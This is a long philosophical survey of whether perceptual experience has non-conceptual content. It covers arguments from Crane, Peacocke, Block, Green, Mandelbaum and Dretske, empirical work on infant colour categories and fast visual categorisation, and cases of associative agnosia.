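1. In the illusion, a single perceptual state represents something as both moving and not moving.
2. No state with conceptual content can have a contradictory content.
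3. So this perceptual state doesn't have conceptual content.

D. H. Mellor disputed the argument in the same year. One reply to premise 1 is that the viewer has two perceptions, one of a moving rock and one of a still rock, and no perception of a rock that is both. People often have beliefs that conflict in this way without believing a contradiction. But they usually don't notice the conflict, whereas the illusion is striking because the same rock seems to move and stay still at once. Crane describes it as one conscious perception with explicitly contradictory content.

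Premise 2 looks weaker. Nobody can knowingly believe that a rock is both moving and not moving, but anyone can understand that claim, or suppose it is true in order to refute it. Either way, they are using concepts to entertain a contradiction. The restriction on contradictions therefore seems to apply to belief rather than to all conceptual content. The illusion then shows that seeing something differs from believing it, which a conceptualist can accept.

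Crane has a broader argument that doesn't depend on this illusion. He takes concepts to be the parts of beliefs that explain how we reason from one belief to another. If you believe that cup A is cracked, that cup B is cracked and that A and B are different cups, you can infer that at least two things are cracked. The inference is valid only because the same part, "cracked", occurs in the first two beliefs.

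Crane argues that perceptions don't stand in relations of this kind to one another. You can't infer a perception that a table is brown and rectangular from separate perceptions of its colour and its shape. Either you already see both together, or what you infer is a belief. Perceptions also don't change in response to evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even after you have measured them. Crane concludes that perceptions lack the structure that makes the contents of beliefs conceptual.

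Crane considers the objection that nobody can see that a table is brown and rectangular without seeing that it is brown, which suggests that perceptions, like beliefs, have parts. He answers that perceptions have a different kind of structure. You can believe that there is a brown table in the next room without any view about its exact shape, but a normal perceiver who sees a brown table also sees its actual shape.

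That is a real difference between seeing and believing, but it may not support Crane's conclusion that perception is non-conceptual. Even if you can't infer one perception from another, you can believe exactly what you see and then reason from it. McDowell thinks this is possible only because the content of your experience is already conceptual.

### Peacocke's scenario content

If the content of experience isn't made up of concepts, its defenders have to say what it does consist of. Peacocke's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most developed proposal, is that we can specify it by describing how the space around the perceiver would have to be. The procedure is roughly this:

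1. Fix an origin and a set of axes on the perceiver's body, so that places are, for example, ahead of her or to her left.
2. For each point in her perceptual field that she can just distinguish from its neighbours, state whether there is a surface there.
3. Where there is one, give its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation.
4. Take together all the ways of filling the space around her that fit these values. These make up the content of the experience, which is accurate if the space really is filled in one of those ways.

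Peacocke calls this positioned scenario content. Whoever works through the procedure needs concepts such as saturation, but the perceiver doesn't. The account can handle red27 because it assigns every point an exact hue. It also fits Peacocke's earlier observation that we see distances without measuring them. A table looks a definite distance away, but not in inches rather than centimetres.

Scenario content misses some differences in how things look. You can see a square turned 45 degrees as either a tilted square or an upright diamond. The figure looks different when you switch between the two, but the scenario content stays the same because nothing changes at any point in space.

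To explain this, Peacocke adds a second layer, proto-propositional content, which consists of objects, properties and relations. You perceive the figure's symmetry about lines through the middle of its sides when you see it as a square, and about lines through its corners when you see it as a diamond. The content is still non-conceptual, because you can perceive these symmetries without the concepts of symmetry, side or angle. A conceptualist would say that you apply the concept of a square in one case and of a diamond in the other, much as Settegast says of the duck and the rabbit.

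Michael Tye thinks Peacocke makes this too complicated. At one point, Peacocke explains the difference by saying experience presents the same property in different ways. Tye wants to explain how things look entirely by which properties an experience represents. So he suggests that you see the figure as square in both cases, but in one you also see it as tilted and in the other as upright.

Tye's version is simpler, but it needs one more step. The figure is always both tilted if you go by its sides and upright if you go by its corners, so Tye has to say which of these facts you perceive at a given moment. Peacocke's two symmetries seem like a good way to do that.

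### Whether the state or its content is non-conceptual

Alex Byrne, Jeff Speaks and Thomas Crowther use Heck's distinction between states and contents to argue that many arguments in this debate establish less than their proponents claim. State non-conceptualism is the view that a person can have an experience without having the concepts needed to specify its content. Content non-conceptualism is the further claim that experiences and beliefs have different kinds of content.

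Premise 3 of the fineness-of-grain argument moves from state non-conceptualism to content non-conceptualism. If a woman who has no concept of red27 can still see that a chip is red27, then state non-conceptualism is true of her experience. But a colour expert might believe that the chip is red27, and the woman's experience could have exactly the same content as the expert's belief. If contents are sets of possible worlds, as Stalnaker holds, the two can be the same. Shared content would also make it easier to explain how people come to believe exactly what they see. The learning argument has the same gap, while the waterfall argument is directly about content.

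Heck accepted in 2007 that the usual version of the fineness-of-grain argument has this fault, and tried to construct a version that avoids it. Heck also observed that someone who sees two separate patches of the same blue can wonder whether they are the same shade. Heck thinks this question couldn't arise if the perceiver were simply using one concept twice.

Bermúdez responds to the charge by asking why beliefs should require concepts and perceptions should not, if both have the same kind of content. Saying that they play different roles in the mind doesn't answer this, since we would still need to know why one role requires concepts and the other doesn't. It also doesn't help to say that perceptions have a phenomenal character and beliefs don't, because it isn't clear why a state without phenomenal character should need concepts. Bermúdez thinks a difference in content is the natural explanation.

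Toribio's argument would also close the gap, but it won't persuade Stalnaker, because it relies on the requirement that content reflect how a creature apprehends the world.

Eva Schmidt thinks both sides have focused too much on which concepts a person has. In *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, she compares this to the rule that you must have an address to have a German bank account. You learn very little from the rule about what a bank account is, and nothing about what is in it. Like Block, Schmidt asks instead which concepts a person uses in having the experience.

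Even a concept that affects an experience need not be part of its content. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, because a truly grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Fiona Macpherson accepts that their knowledge of bananas changed how the picture looked, but argues that someone without the relevant colour concepts could have the same type of experience.

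Schmidt defends the step from states to contents in *Nonconceptual Content*, a chapter of her 2015 book. Her principle is that a state has conceptual content if and only if the subject must use all the relevant concepts to be in it. She supports this partly by appealing to the subject's point of view. When you look around a room, you are confronted with objects and their properties, not propositions or sets of possible worlds. In thought, by contrast, you grasp a proposition by using the concepts that make it up.

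She also supports her principle by appealing to the role of experience in giving us reasons for our beliefs. She notes that most parties to this debate allow, and some require, that a person must be aware of these reasons. Someone who thinks an experience can justify a belief without that awareness has less reason to accept her principle.

State non-conceptualism may be enough to answer the question of whether experience requires concepts. If a woman can see red27 without having a concept of it, her experience doesn't depend on that concept, whatever kind of content the experience has.

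### Perceivers who already have some concepts

The woman with the paint chips has the concepts of red, colour and difference, and can say that the chips look different. People who see the waterfall illusion can describe it. The child in front of the cathode ray tube may know what grey things are. The learning argument comes closest to describing a perceiver without concepts, but it assumes that the learner already has experiences.

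Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, distinguish the arguments based on fine shades and illusions from the claim that creatures with no concepts can represent the world. Many philosophers accept non-conceptual content in adults but deny that a creature without concepts could be in a state with content. They can say that the woman, who has no concept of red27, can see it only because she has other concepts, such as that of red. If they are right, we cannot draw conclusions from her case about an infant or an animal that has no concepts.

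## Infants who sort colours without colour concepts

Block's argument from infant colour vision concerns perceivers with far fewer concepts than the woman with the paint chips. He doesn't claim that infants have no concepts at all, and he thinks they may have at least the beginnings of concepts of shape, size and kind. But he argues that for several months they see colours without using any concept of colour:

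1. Infants between about 6 and 11 months old perceive colour categories such as blue and green.
2. They do not normally use concepts of these categories.
3. So someone can perceive a category without using a concept of it.

If he is right, infants have perceptual states that represent a category as such without using a concept of it. He calls these states perceptual category representations and thinks they appear at 4 to 6 months. He thinks colour concepts start to develop at 11 or 12 months, and concepts tied to colour words at about three years.

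In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a reply to Block, E. J. Green explains why the infant argument matters even to people who accept the argument from fineness of grain. Weak conceptualism is the view that perception needs concepts only when it represents categories. A weak conceptualist can agree that you see the exact shade red27 without a concept of it, so the paint chips don't refute her. But she holds that you can't see it as red without using the concept of red, and an infant who sees blue as a category without using a concept of blue would be a counterexample. Green doesn't defend the stronger view that all perception is conceptual, but thinks Block has failed to establish either of his premises.

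### Evidence that infants see colour categories

Infants can't describe what they see, so psychologists measure where they look and for how long. Colour habituation experiments work like Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment. Experimenters show an infant the same colour until her looking time drops, usually by half, and then show her a new colour to see whether she looks longer.

Marc Bornstein and colleagues used this method with four-month-olds in 1976. The infants' interest returned when the new colour belonged to a different category, but not when it was another shade from the same category. Both new colours were equally far in wavelength from the original. Green points out that equal differences in wavelength are not equally easy to see, so the colours from different categories may have been easier to tell apart anyway.

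Anna Franklin and colleagues (2005) found that four-month-olds look sooner at a blue patch on green than at a green patch on a different green. They measured the distance between colours in a standard colour space, which matches how different two colours look more closely than wavelength does, though not perfectly. They also gave the patch and its background the same luminance.

In 2017 Alice Skelton, Franklin and others mapped the colour categories of infants aged 4 to 6 months. They used colours of one lightness from the chart that the World Color Survey had used to compare colour words across languages. Each infant got used to one colour and then saw it beside a new one. If infants showed little or no preference for the new colour, the researchers counted the two as one category. They found five categories, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Infants can often tell two colours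 from the same category apart when they see them together, so their grouping isn't just a failure to see the difference.

Four of the five boundaries match ones that are common in the world's languages. But infants also separate green from blue, which many languages cover with one word, and a greenish brown from a brownish green, which English colour words don't distinguish. Infants this young can't have learned their categories from words. The researchers think that four of the five categories come from the way early vision compares red with green and yellow with blue.

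These experiments show that infants treat colour differences across a category boundary as larger than differences within a category. Block's argument also requires that infants represent the categories themselves. He compares their perception to seeing a rainbow, where the wavelength changes smoothly but you see rough stripes. Two points in the red stripe differ slightly in shade, yet both look red. Block suggests that people discriminate better between stripes than within them because they see each stripe as having a distinct colour, and he thinks the same explanation fits the infants.

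### Evidence that they do not use colour concepts

Teresa Wilcox (1999) tested whether infants react when an object seems to change while out of sight. One object went behind a screen and a different one came out on the other side. If the screen is too narrow to hide two objects, this looks to adults like a single object changing. At 4.5 months, infants who saw a box go in and a ball come out looked longer when the screen was narrow than when it was wide. At 7.5 months they also reacted when a duck turned into a truck. They did not react to a red ball turning into a green one until 11.5 months.

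Polly Tremoulet and colleagues (2000) tested 12-month-olds with a wider screen. A disc, for example, came out from behind the screen and went back, and then a triangle did the same. When the screen went up, the infants saw either the same two objects or a pair that didn't match them. They looked longer at a mismatch in shape but not at a mismatch in colour. Each object took about four seconds to come out, pause and return, so the infants had to remember the disc for that long while watching the triangle. Block argues that only working memory, the short-term store we use in reasoning, could hold the disc under these conditions. The infants' working memory seems to have kept the shapes but not the colours.

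Experiments on counting give a similar result. If an infant under 12 months sees one shape come out on the left of a screen and another on the right, she expects to find two objects behind it, but not if the objects differ only in colour. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Jean-Rémy Hochmann reported that 12-month-olds could learn that two matching shapes meant a toy would appear on a particular side, but he found no significant sign that they learned the same rule for matching colours. Block warns that a different technique might have revealed that they can learn the colour rule.

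Children still find colours hard to name long after this. In 1980 Mabel Rice taught "red" and "green" to two- and three-year-olds who knew no colour words, and most needed over 1,000 trials spread over several weeks. In his lecture notes *Origins of Mind*, Stephen Butterfill puts the gap between seeing colour categories and having colour concepts at two years or more, but he also holds that acquiring colour concepts depends on acquiring colour words. Block sets a lower standard for having colour concepts, and cites Nancy Soja's finding that many two-year-olds who could only guess at colour words could still use colour to tell their own toy from the experimenter's.

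Wilcox found a way to make younger infants react to colour. In a 2004 study with Catherine Chapa, 7.5-month-olds watched someone use a red container to pour salt and a green one to pound a peg. Afterwards they looked longer when a red ball turned into a green one. In later experiments of this kind, infants needed two demonstrations at 9.5 months and three at 7.5 months. Infants under 9.5 months who had learned about red and green tended not to react to changes between other colours.

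Block takes this to show that infants can notice colours when colour tells them what a thing is for, but that they normally don't. By "notice" he means that the infant pays attention to the colour and also classifies it in thought, or at least takes it into a system that thinks. Block can also use the training to answer the suggestion that young infants ignore colour because they can't keep track of it when the lighting changes. If that were the whole explanation, watching someone pour salt shouldn't help them notice colour.

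### Whether the infants perceive categories or remember them

In a habituation experiment, the infant compares the new colour with one she remembers. Green argues that the categories may therefore affect her memory rather than her perception. Adults' memories of colours drift towards categories, and drift further when they have more colours to remember. Skelton's team describe their results as evidence about "recognition memory". This is a problem for Block, who thinks working memory is partly conceptual.

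Block says in a footnote that infants don't need working memory to prefer a new colour, because they could use iconic memory, which lasts at most a few hundred milliseconds, or fragile memory, which can last for seconds. He considers both purely perceptual. But he also says that seeing the triangle would erase a fragile memory of Tremoulet's disc. A fragile memory of an old colour seems just as likely to disappear when a new colour appears.

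Franklin's 2005 experiment avoids this problem because the patch and its background were on the screen together. The case that infants perceive colour categories therefore depends mostly on how fast their eyes reached the patch.

### The perceptual magnet

Green explains those eye movements without appealing to any representation of a category. The light that reaches your eye from a surface depends on the lighting as well as the surface, so your visual system has to estimate the surface's colour. It may do so partly by treating some shades as more likely than others. If it treats shades near a typical blue or a typical green as more likely, its estimates will shift towards them.

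Naomi Feldman, Thomas Griffiths and James Morgan worked out the mathematics for speech sounds in 2009. In their model, a speaker aims at a particular sound, and noise changes it before the listener perceives it. The sounds people aim at within one category vary around a mean μ with variance σc². The noise has variance σs². If the listener hears S and there is only one category, the best estimate of the intended sound is:

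(σc² × S + σs² × μ) / (σc² + σs²)

The listener's estimate is a weighted average of what they heard and the middle of the category. The more noise there is, the more the estimate moves towards the middle. If there are two categories, the listener makes an estimate for each and weights it by the probability that the sound came from that category.

To apply this to colour, imagine a scale with a typical green at 0 and a typical blue at 10. Let σc² be 1 and σs² be 4, and suppose that greens and blues are equally common. For a stimulus at 4, the estimate is 0.8 if the surface is green and 8.8 if it is blue. The probability that it is blue is 1/(1 + e^(10 − 2S)), which comes to about 0.119. The weighted estimate is therefore about 1.75. Four evenly spaced stimuli give these results:

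| Stimulus | Estimate if green | Estimate if blue | Probability of blue | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 0.0025 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 0.119 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0.881 | 8.25 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0.9975 | 9.58 |

Neighbouring stimuli are 2 apart, but their perceived values are 1.33, 6.49 and 1.33 apart. The two shades on either side of the boundary look almost five times as different as neighbours on the same side. These numbers don't come from measurements of infants, and real colours may produce a much weaker effect, but the effect is in the direction Franklin's team found. A blue patch would stand out more against green than against another blue, so an infant would find it sooner.

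The visual system could get the same answers without the categories green and blue, even though the calculation mentions them. Adding the two bell curves together gives a single curve with two humps that shows the frequency of each shade, and the best estimate based on that curve is exactly the same. Each perceived value is also a particular shade, such as 8.25, and never just "blue". By Dretske's test of extraction, a perceiver who worked this way would not represent the category at all.

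There is some evidence of such a bias in adults. Gi-Yeul Bae and colleagues (2015) asked people to find the colour of a square on a colour wheel. Their choices drifted towards the shades that other people had picked as the best examples of colour words, even while the square was in view, and the drift was stronger once it had gone. Bae's team explained this with a model that includes categories, but they conceded that a bias towards certain shades might be enough to explain the drift. Green claims only that the evidence fits both explanations, and that seems right.

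The magnet hypothesis also challenges another part of Block's theory. He holds that all perception is iconic, meaning that perceptual states vary by degrees along with what they represent, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross asks how an all-or-nothing category could fit this description. One answer is that categorical perception only stretches some parts of the range of colours and squeezes others, so what we perceive still varies by degrees. But if that is all that happens, the infants' eye movements are not evidence that they perceive categories.

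Gross also suggests that better evidence might come from finding that every shade of blue has the same effects on later processing, which would be some reason to think the shades share a label. Block would still have to show that the label belongs to perception and not to a later stage. Gross adds that researchers haven't settled whether categorical perception of colour occurs at all. Block published replies to him and other critics in 2025.

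### Noticing a colour change without surprise

Block's other premise, that infants don't normally use colour concepts, depends on their failure to look longer when a colour changes. But people often notice things that don't surprise them. A white car looks different when it drives into the shade, and nobody stares at it for that reason. Green describes three ways in which an infant might fail to react to Wilcox's balls:

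- She didn't apply a colour concept to either ball.
- She applied one to each ball but didn't compare them.
- She noticed the change but didn't think it mattered.

Only the first would support Block.

Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser (2009) tried to make the comparison between colour and shape fairer by finding a colour difference and a shape difference that attracted infants' attention equally well. To do this, they showed nine-month-olds pairs of objects and recorded which one the infants looked at first. They then tested other nine-month-olds with these objects. One object went behind a screen for two seconds, and when the screen was removed the infants saw either the same object or one that differed in colour or shape. They looked longer after both kinds of change, but the effect lasted for three trials with colour and only one with shape.

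These infants had no training that linked colour to function. Woods and Wilcox (2010) found that untrained 7.5-month-olds also reacted when a ball changed in both colour and luminance, but not when it changed in only one. Green concludes that infants probably do apply colour concepts without prompting, but react only to changes that are striking enough.

Block could reply that Kaldy and Blaser's infants relied on fragile memory, since no second object appeared during the two seconds to disrupt it, and that their surprise therefore didn't involve a concept. This would also explain why Tremoulet's older infants, who had to watch a second object, failed. But it doesn't explain why Wilcox's 7.5-month-olds didn't react, since the ball was out of sight only briefly and nothing else appeared. Differences in how striking the changes were seem to explain more of the results.

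Experiments on adults by Jonathan Flombaum and Brian Scholl raise a further difficulty for Block. The adults often missed colour changes that happened behind screens, although they have colour concepts. Block admits that this weakens his appeal to Wilcox, but he points out that the adults had to watch several objects at once from the corner of the eye, while Wilcox's infants had only one to follow.

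Even if infants don't use colour concepts in these tasks, they may still have them. Firestone and Phillips, in *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, suggest that infants may be able to think about colours but don't. Beck similarly argues in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that it makes sense for infants to rely on shape, since it is a better guide than colour to whether something is the same object. He also thinks that infants who learn to notice colour changes within two or three sessions probably had the concepts already, because they could hardly have formed them so fast.

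Block can accept this, because his argument against weak conceptualism requires only that infants see categories without using the concepts. Beck objects that Block needs the stronger claim that infants lack colour concepts when he later uses the argument against theories on which experience requires access.

Green thinks infants might use a colour concept when they see an object but not when they predict what it will do. That is possible, but it makes weak conceptualism hard to test. If an infant's failure to react to a colour never counts against her having used the concept, we need some other sign that she used it. Green's best evidence that infants form expectations about colour alone, without training, comes from nine-month-olds, whereas the eye-movement effect appears at four months. Weak conceptualists have to say either that infants already use the concepts at four months or that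 four-month-olds don't perceive colour categories. They can give the second answer if they accept the magnet hypothesis.

Infants might look longer at an unexpected object without using any concepts. Green points out that the experiments would then provide no evidence about colour concepts, whatever the results, and therefore assumes for the sake of argument that infants' expectations involve concepts. If that assumption is wrong, Block loses his main evidence, and Green loses the reason for thinking that infants use colour concepts.

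### Very fast categorisation

Firestone and Phillips also doubt that we can safely generalise from infants' colour vision to vision as a whole. Block argues that adults keep the infant's non-conceptual way of seeing colours. He cites a 2021 experiment in which Jasper Hajonides and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to work out which colours people were looking at. The useful signals came overwhelmingly from visual areas at the back of the head, with little or nothing from the frontal areas that Block associates with concepts. He allows that a more sensitive method might find more in the frontal areas. In any case, seeing that something is a face or a bird might require concepts even if seeing colours doesn't.

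Eric Mandelbaum has argued that vision itself applies concepts, because we recognise things so quickly. His main example was an experiment by Molly Potter and colleagues (2014), who showed people 6 or 12 pictures in a row, in some cases for only 13 milliseconds each. The viewers also read a description, such as "flowers" or "bear catching fish", and had to say whether one of the pictures fitted it. They did better than chance even at the fastest speed. Mandelbaum concluded that there was no time to classify the pictures in thought after vision had processed them, so vision must apply the concepts.

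Block replies that the brain can go on processing a picture for much longer than the 13 milliseconds it is on the screen. He borrows a comparison with a car wash, where one car can dry while the next is washed. Potter's viewers had 200 milliseconds between the last picture and any description that followed it, and then as long as they liked to answer. They could have applied concepts during that time.

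Block also cites Maguire and Howe (2016), who followed the pictures with patterns of lines and edges. Viewers then failed when each picture lasted 13 or 27 milliseconds but succeeded at 53. Block infers that the viewers' brains were still working on the edges in the earlier picture when the lines arrived, and so were some way from applying a concept.

Mandelbaum (2024), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block*, replies that viewers in the same study still succeeded at 13 milliseconds with two of the four kinds of pattern. A later study by Howe found that viewers succeeded at 31 milliseconds even with coloured lines. This supports Potter's result, but it doesn't show when the viewers applied the concepts, which is what Block disputes.

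Mandelbaum now relies more on how quickly people respond. People's eyes can reach a face about 100 milliseconds after it appears, and they tend to look at the face even when the task is to find a vehicle. In a 2005 study by Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher, as soon as people could tell that a picture showed anything at all, they could also tell its general kind, such as bird. Psychologists call this the basic level, which is more specific than animal. People needed longer to identify more specific kinds, such as hooded warbler.

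Block says this speed is no surprise, because part of what makes a category basic is that people apply it quickly. Mandelbaum replies that basic-level categories also have short names and that children learn them early, and neither fact implies that we should see them faster. Mandelbaum has a point, but the fast responses may still not involve concepts in Block's sense, which have to be available for reasoning. An infant's eyes also jump quickly to a patch of a different colour, and that speed alone doesn't show that she has classified the colour in thought.

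Mandelbaum also argues from the purpose of fast recognition. People spot snakes sooner than most other things, presumably because this helped their ancestors survive. He argues that a system for detecting snakes would be useless if it represented only a snake-like shape, so it must deliver the concept of a snake. But a state could represent snakes as snakes, and make you jump back, even if you couldn't use it in an inference. Block calls such a state a perceptual category representation. The usefulness of spotting snakes is therefore a reason to think that vision represents categories, but not that it needs concepts to do so.

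Bria Long and colleagues found that people can quickly sort pictures of animals from pictures of artefacts without recognising what is in them. They distorted the pictures so that viewers could no longer say what the objects were, but kept much of the texture and curvature. Viewers still found a distorted animal faster among distorted artefacts than among other distorted animals.

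## Seeing a thing without knowing what it is

Immanuel Kant describes a man who sees a house in the distance but has never come across one before and does not know what it is for. The example appears in the *Jäsche Logic* (1800), a handbook that his former student Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture notes. According to Kant, the man has the same object before him as someone who knows that people live in it, but their cognition differs in form. The man has only an intuition, Kant's term for a representation that presents a particular thing directly, while the other person has both an intuition and a concept.

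Kant's man presumably has plenty of other concepts. He may think of the house as big, or as nearer than the hills behind it, so he is in much the same position as Crane's child in front of the cathode ray tube. Kant says that the man and someone who knows about houses have the same object before them, but this doesn't settle whether the house looks the same to both, since one object can look different to two people.

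### Awareness of things and awareness of facts

Dretske thinks a thing can look exactly the same to someone who knows what it is and someone who doesn't. In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) he called seeing "non-epistemic" when it doesn't depend on any belief about the thing seen. In *Conscious Experience* (2002, first published in 1993), he distinguishes thing-awareness from fact-awareness. A cat can smell burning toast as well as a cook can, so both are thing-aware of it. Only the cook is also fact-aware, because being aware that the toast is burning requires the concept of burning.

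When Dretske first saw an armadillo, on a road in Texas, he didn't know what armadillos were, but he saw it well enough to swerve. He didn't even need to recognise it as an animal to see it, since people sometimes mistake an animal for a rock or a bush and still see it.

Perhaps seeing a thing requires seeing that it is a thing of some sort. Dretske answers that a concept that applies to everything we can be aware of isn't much of a concept, and he doubts that infants and animals have it. If the concept is that of a solid object, Spelke might disagree about infants. But we also see shadows and flashes without taking them for solid objects, so seeing can't always require that concept.

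### An unnoticed spot

Dretske then argues that people can experience things they don't even notice. He asks readers to glance at two clusters of spots, Alpha and Beta, which are the same except that Alpha has one extra spot. He calls this one Spot. Suppose you look for a second or two, long enough to see every spot, and don't notice any difference. The argument goes like this:

1. You saw every spot in Alpha, including Spot.
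2. Seeing a thing involves having a conscious experience of it.
3. So your experience of Alpha included an experience of Spot, and your experience of Beta included nothing that corresponded to it.
4. You weren't aware that the clusters differed, or that your experiences of them did.
5. So a person's experiences can differ without her being aware that they do.

In Dretske's terms, you were thing-aware of what made the clusters different but not fact-aware that they differed. He compares this to talking to a friend for twenty minutes in broad daylight without noticing that he has grown a moustache. It would be odd to say you hadn't seen the moustache.

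The obvious objection to premise 1 is that you may not have experienced Spot, even though light from it reached your eye and your visual system registered it. In an experiment by the psychologist Irvin Rock, people looked at a figure with a few small wiggles on one side. When asked which of two figures they had seen, one with the wiggles and one without, they did no better than chance. Rock concluded that something had been missing from their perception of the wiggles. The result fits his explanation, but it also fits Dretske's reply that they may well have seen the wiggles without being aware that the wiggles were there.

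Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, denies that there is any important difference between seeing something non-epistemically and not seeing it at all. In his example, Betsy is hunting for a thimble that is right in front of her but that she hasn't spotted, while a child smirks behind her back. Dennett holds that her relation to the thimble is not importantly different from her relation to the smirk. He thinks people believe otherwise because they don't know how vision works. We see much less detail away from the centre of our gaze, and we don't keep a record of the whole scene to compare from one moment to the next.

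In 1993, Dretske replied to such doubts with an experiment by Heinrich Klüver, who had trained monkeys to choose the larger of two rectangles, whatever their actual sizes. Dretske argued that the rectangles must have looked different to the monkeys before they learned the rule, because otherwise they could never have learned it. But the only clear requirement for learning the rule is that information about size reaches the brain. Blindsight patients also use visual information, and they deny having any experience of it.

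In *What We See*, a later lecture, Dretske offers a test in which you glance at thirteen grey balls and see that none of them is black. If one had been black, you would have spotted it at once. Dretske infers that you knew of each ball that it was grey, although you couldn't say how many there were. To learn that a ball is grey just by looking, you must see either the ball or something else that tells you its colour, and he rules out the second option here. So you saw all thirteen. With twelve balls you would have seen one fewer, and an experimenter could know this even if you couldn't tell the two displays apart.

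This test is better than relying on what we would ordinarily say about moustaches, because an experimenter can check how people perform. But you could also spot a black ball if your visual system signalled only the odd one out, without representing the colour of each grey one. The test also works by finding out what the viewer knows, so although it could show that you experienced more balls than you realised, it can't show that you experienced something you knew nothing about.

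### Recognising a shape in memory

The philosopher Michael Martin applied the notion of non-conceptual content to the study of memory in 1992, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He looked for evidence of non-conceptual experience in what people remember. Suppose a girl plays a board game with an odd-looking die and has no concept of a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. Some years later she learns about dodecahedra, remembers the game and realises that the die was one. If her memory preserves how the die looked, it must have looked that shape to her before she had the concept.

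But the memory may have changed, as memories of colours do. The girl's vague memory of a die with many faces may have turned into a memory of the solid in her geometry book.

Experimenters could test this by giving each child a die with ten, twelve or twenty faces to play with, teaching all the children what a dodecahedron is, and later asking each child to pick out the die they had used. If the new concept reshapes the memory, children who played with the ten- or twenty-sided dice should tend to pick the twelve-sided one. If they mostly pick correctly, they must have kept information about the shape from the game, since they couldn't have learned from the geometry lesson which die they had used.

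Even this wouldn't refute McDowell. He would say the girl had the concept "that shape" while she was looking at the die. She also recognised the shape years later, so she meets his condition that a concept must outlast the sample. Martin's argument works better against someone who thinks she needed the general concept of a dodecahedron.

Someone could also object that the girl's brain stored the shape without her ever experiencing it. This seems less likely than it did for Spot, because she was looking at the die and noticed that it was odd. Dretske thinks we can also remember things we never noticed. For example, you can work out how many windows your childhood home had by imagining walking through it and counting them. But you may well have noticed each window at some time without counting them all. Rock's experiment is a better test, and his subjects didn't seem to remember the wiggles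 at all.

Dretske also mentions Elizabeth, a woman with an extraordinary visual memory. In 1970 Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka reported that she had looked at a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye for a minute and then at a second pattern with the other eye. By combining the second pattern with her memory of the first, she saw a figure in depth, which other people see only if they view both patterns at once. She can hardly have formed a thought about each dot. This suggests that people can retain far more visual detail than they notice. But Elizabeth was only one person, and her brain may have matched up the dots without her experiencing each one.

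### Patients who see but do not recognise

People with associative agnosia can see a familiar thing's shape well enough to copy it, but can't recognise the thing by sight. The condition is rare and generally follows damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, according to *Perception of High-Level Content and the Argument from Associative Agnosia* (2018). In 1968 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described it as "a normal percept stripped of its meaning".

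Bayne (2009), in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content*, quotes from a case report that Alan Rubens and Frank Benson published in 1971. For his first three weeks in hospital, their patient couldn't identify common objects by sight and didn't know what was on his plate until he tasted it. He could describe a stethoscope only as a long cord with something round at one end, and wondered whether it was a watch. He thought a can opener might be a key. As soon as he touched an object, he knew what it was.

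The patient could see well enough to make excellent copies of drawings, but he still couldn't say what they showed. He easily matched drawings of objects he couldn't identify, and he could tell apart complicated patterns that differed only slightly. He sometimes made mistakes on these patterns because he counted a flaw in the paper or the printer's ink as part of the pattern. But he could sort drawings by the kind of thing they showed only if he could first name the things.

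The patient had lost more than the names of objects. Someone who has only forgotten the word "comb" can still show you how to use one. This patient couldn't demonstrate the use of an object he couldn't name, and when he misnamed an object, he demonstrated the wrong use.

Two other conditions can look similar. Patients with apperceptive agnosia have trouble seeing shapes. Block says they can often see colour and texture but may not be able to tell whether they are looking at one object or two. They find it hard to copy a drawing, even when they can draw the same thing from memory with their eyes closed.

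In semantic dementia, a progressive disease of the temporal lobes, patients lose their knowledge of what things are. Touching a comb or hearing the word "comb" doesn't help much, because they no longer know what combs are. They can usually copy a picture while it is in front of them. When they have to draw it from memory a few seconds later, some give a duck four legs, presumably because most of the animals they can still think of have four.

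| | Apperceptive agnosia | Associative agnosia | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a drawing in view | Poor | Often good | Usually good |
| Recognising the object by touch | Usually possible | Usually possible | Impaired |
| Saying what it is for, given its name | Usually possible | Mostly possible | Impaired |

Unlike Kant's man, who never had the concept of a house, Rubens and Benson's patient with associative agnosia still had the concept of a pipe but couldn't apply it to what he saw. He could describe the shape of the stethoscope, so it is hard to doubt that he saw it and had an experience of it. So you can experience a thing without recognising what it is or using the concept of that kind of thing. A conceptualist can accept this, because the patient was using other concepts, those of a cord and of being round. The patient with semantic dementia who copies a picture of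 a duck is harder for the conceptualist to explain, but she may still think of it as an animal, or as having a curved line here and a pointed bit there.

### Whether kinds are part of what we experience

Philosophers also use agnosia to argue that recognising something changes the experience of seeing it. Dretske denies this. In *What We See* he imagines a gardener and a novice looking at the same daffodil from the same angle and in the same light. Only the gardener sees that it is a daffodil, but Dretske says they have exactly the same experience.

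Bayne calls this kind of view conservative. Conservatives think that the phenomenal character of seeing depends only on what philosophers call low-level properties, such as colour, shape, position and motion. Liberals, including Bayne, think it can also depend on high-level properties such as being a tomato or a telephone. Each side appeals to introspection and neither convinces the other, so Bayne argues from agnosia instead:

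1. What it is like for the patient to see a stethoscope has changed since he lost the ability to recognise one.
2. His visual system still represents low-level properties as it did before.
3. So the change is due to the loss of a high-level representation, of the object as a stethoscope.
4. So high-level representations can contribute to the phenomenal character of seeing.

The evidence for premise 2 is that he could match and copy drawings, and did very well when asked to recall what he had just seen. Many agnosic patients have lost some low-level vision, but Bayne argues that this can't fully explain their failure to recognise things, because their sight is sometimes no worse than that of patients who can.

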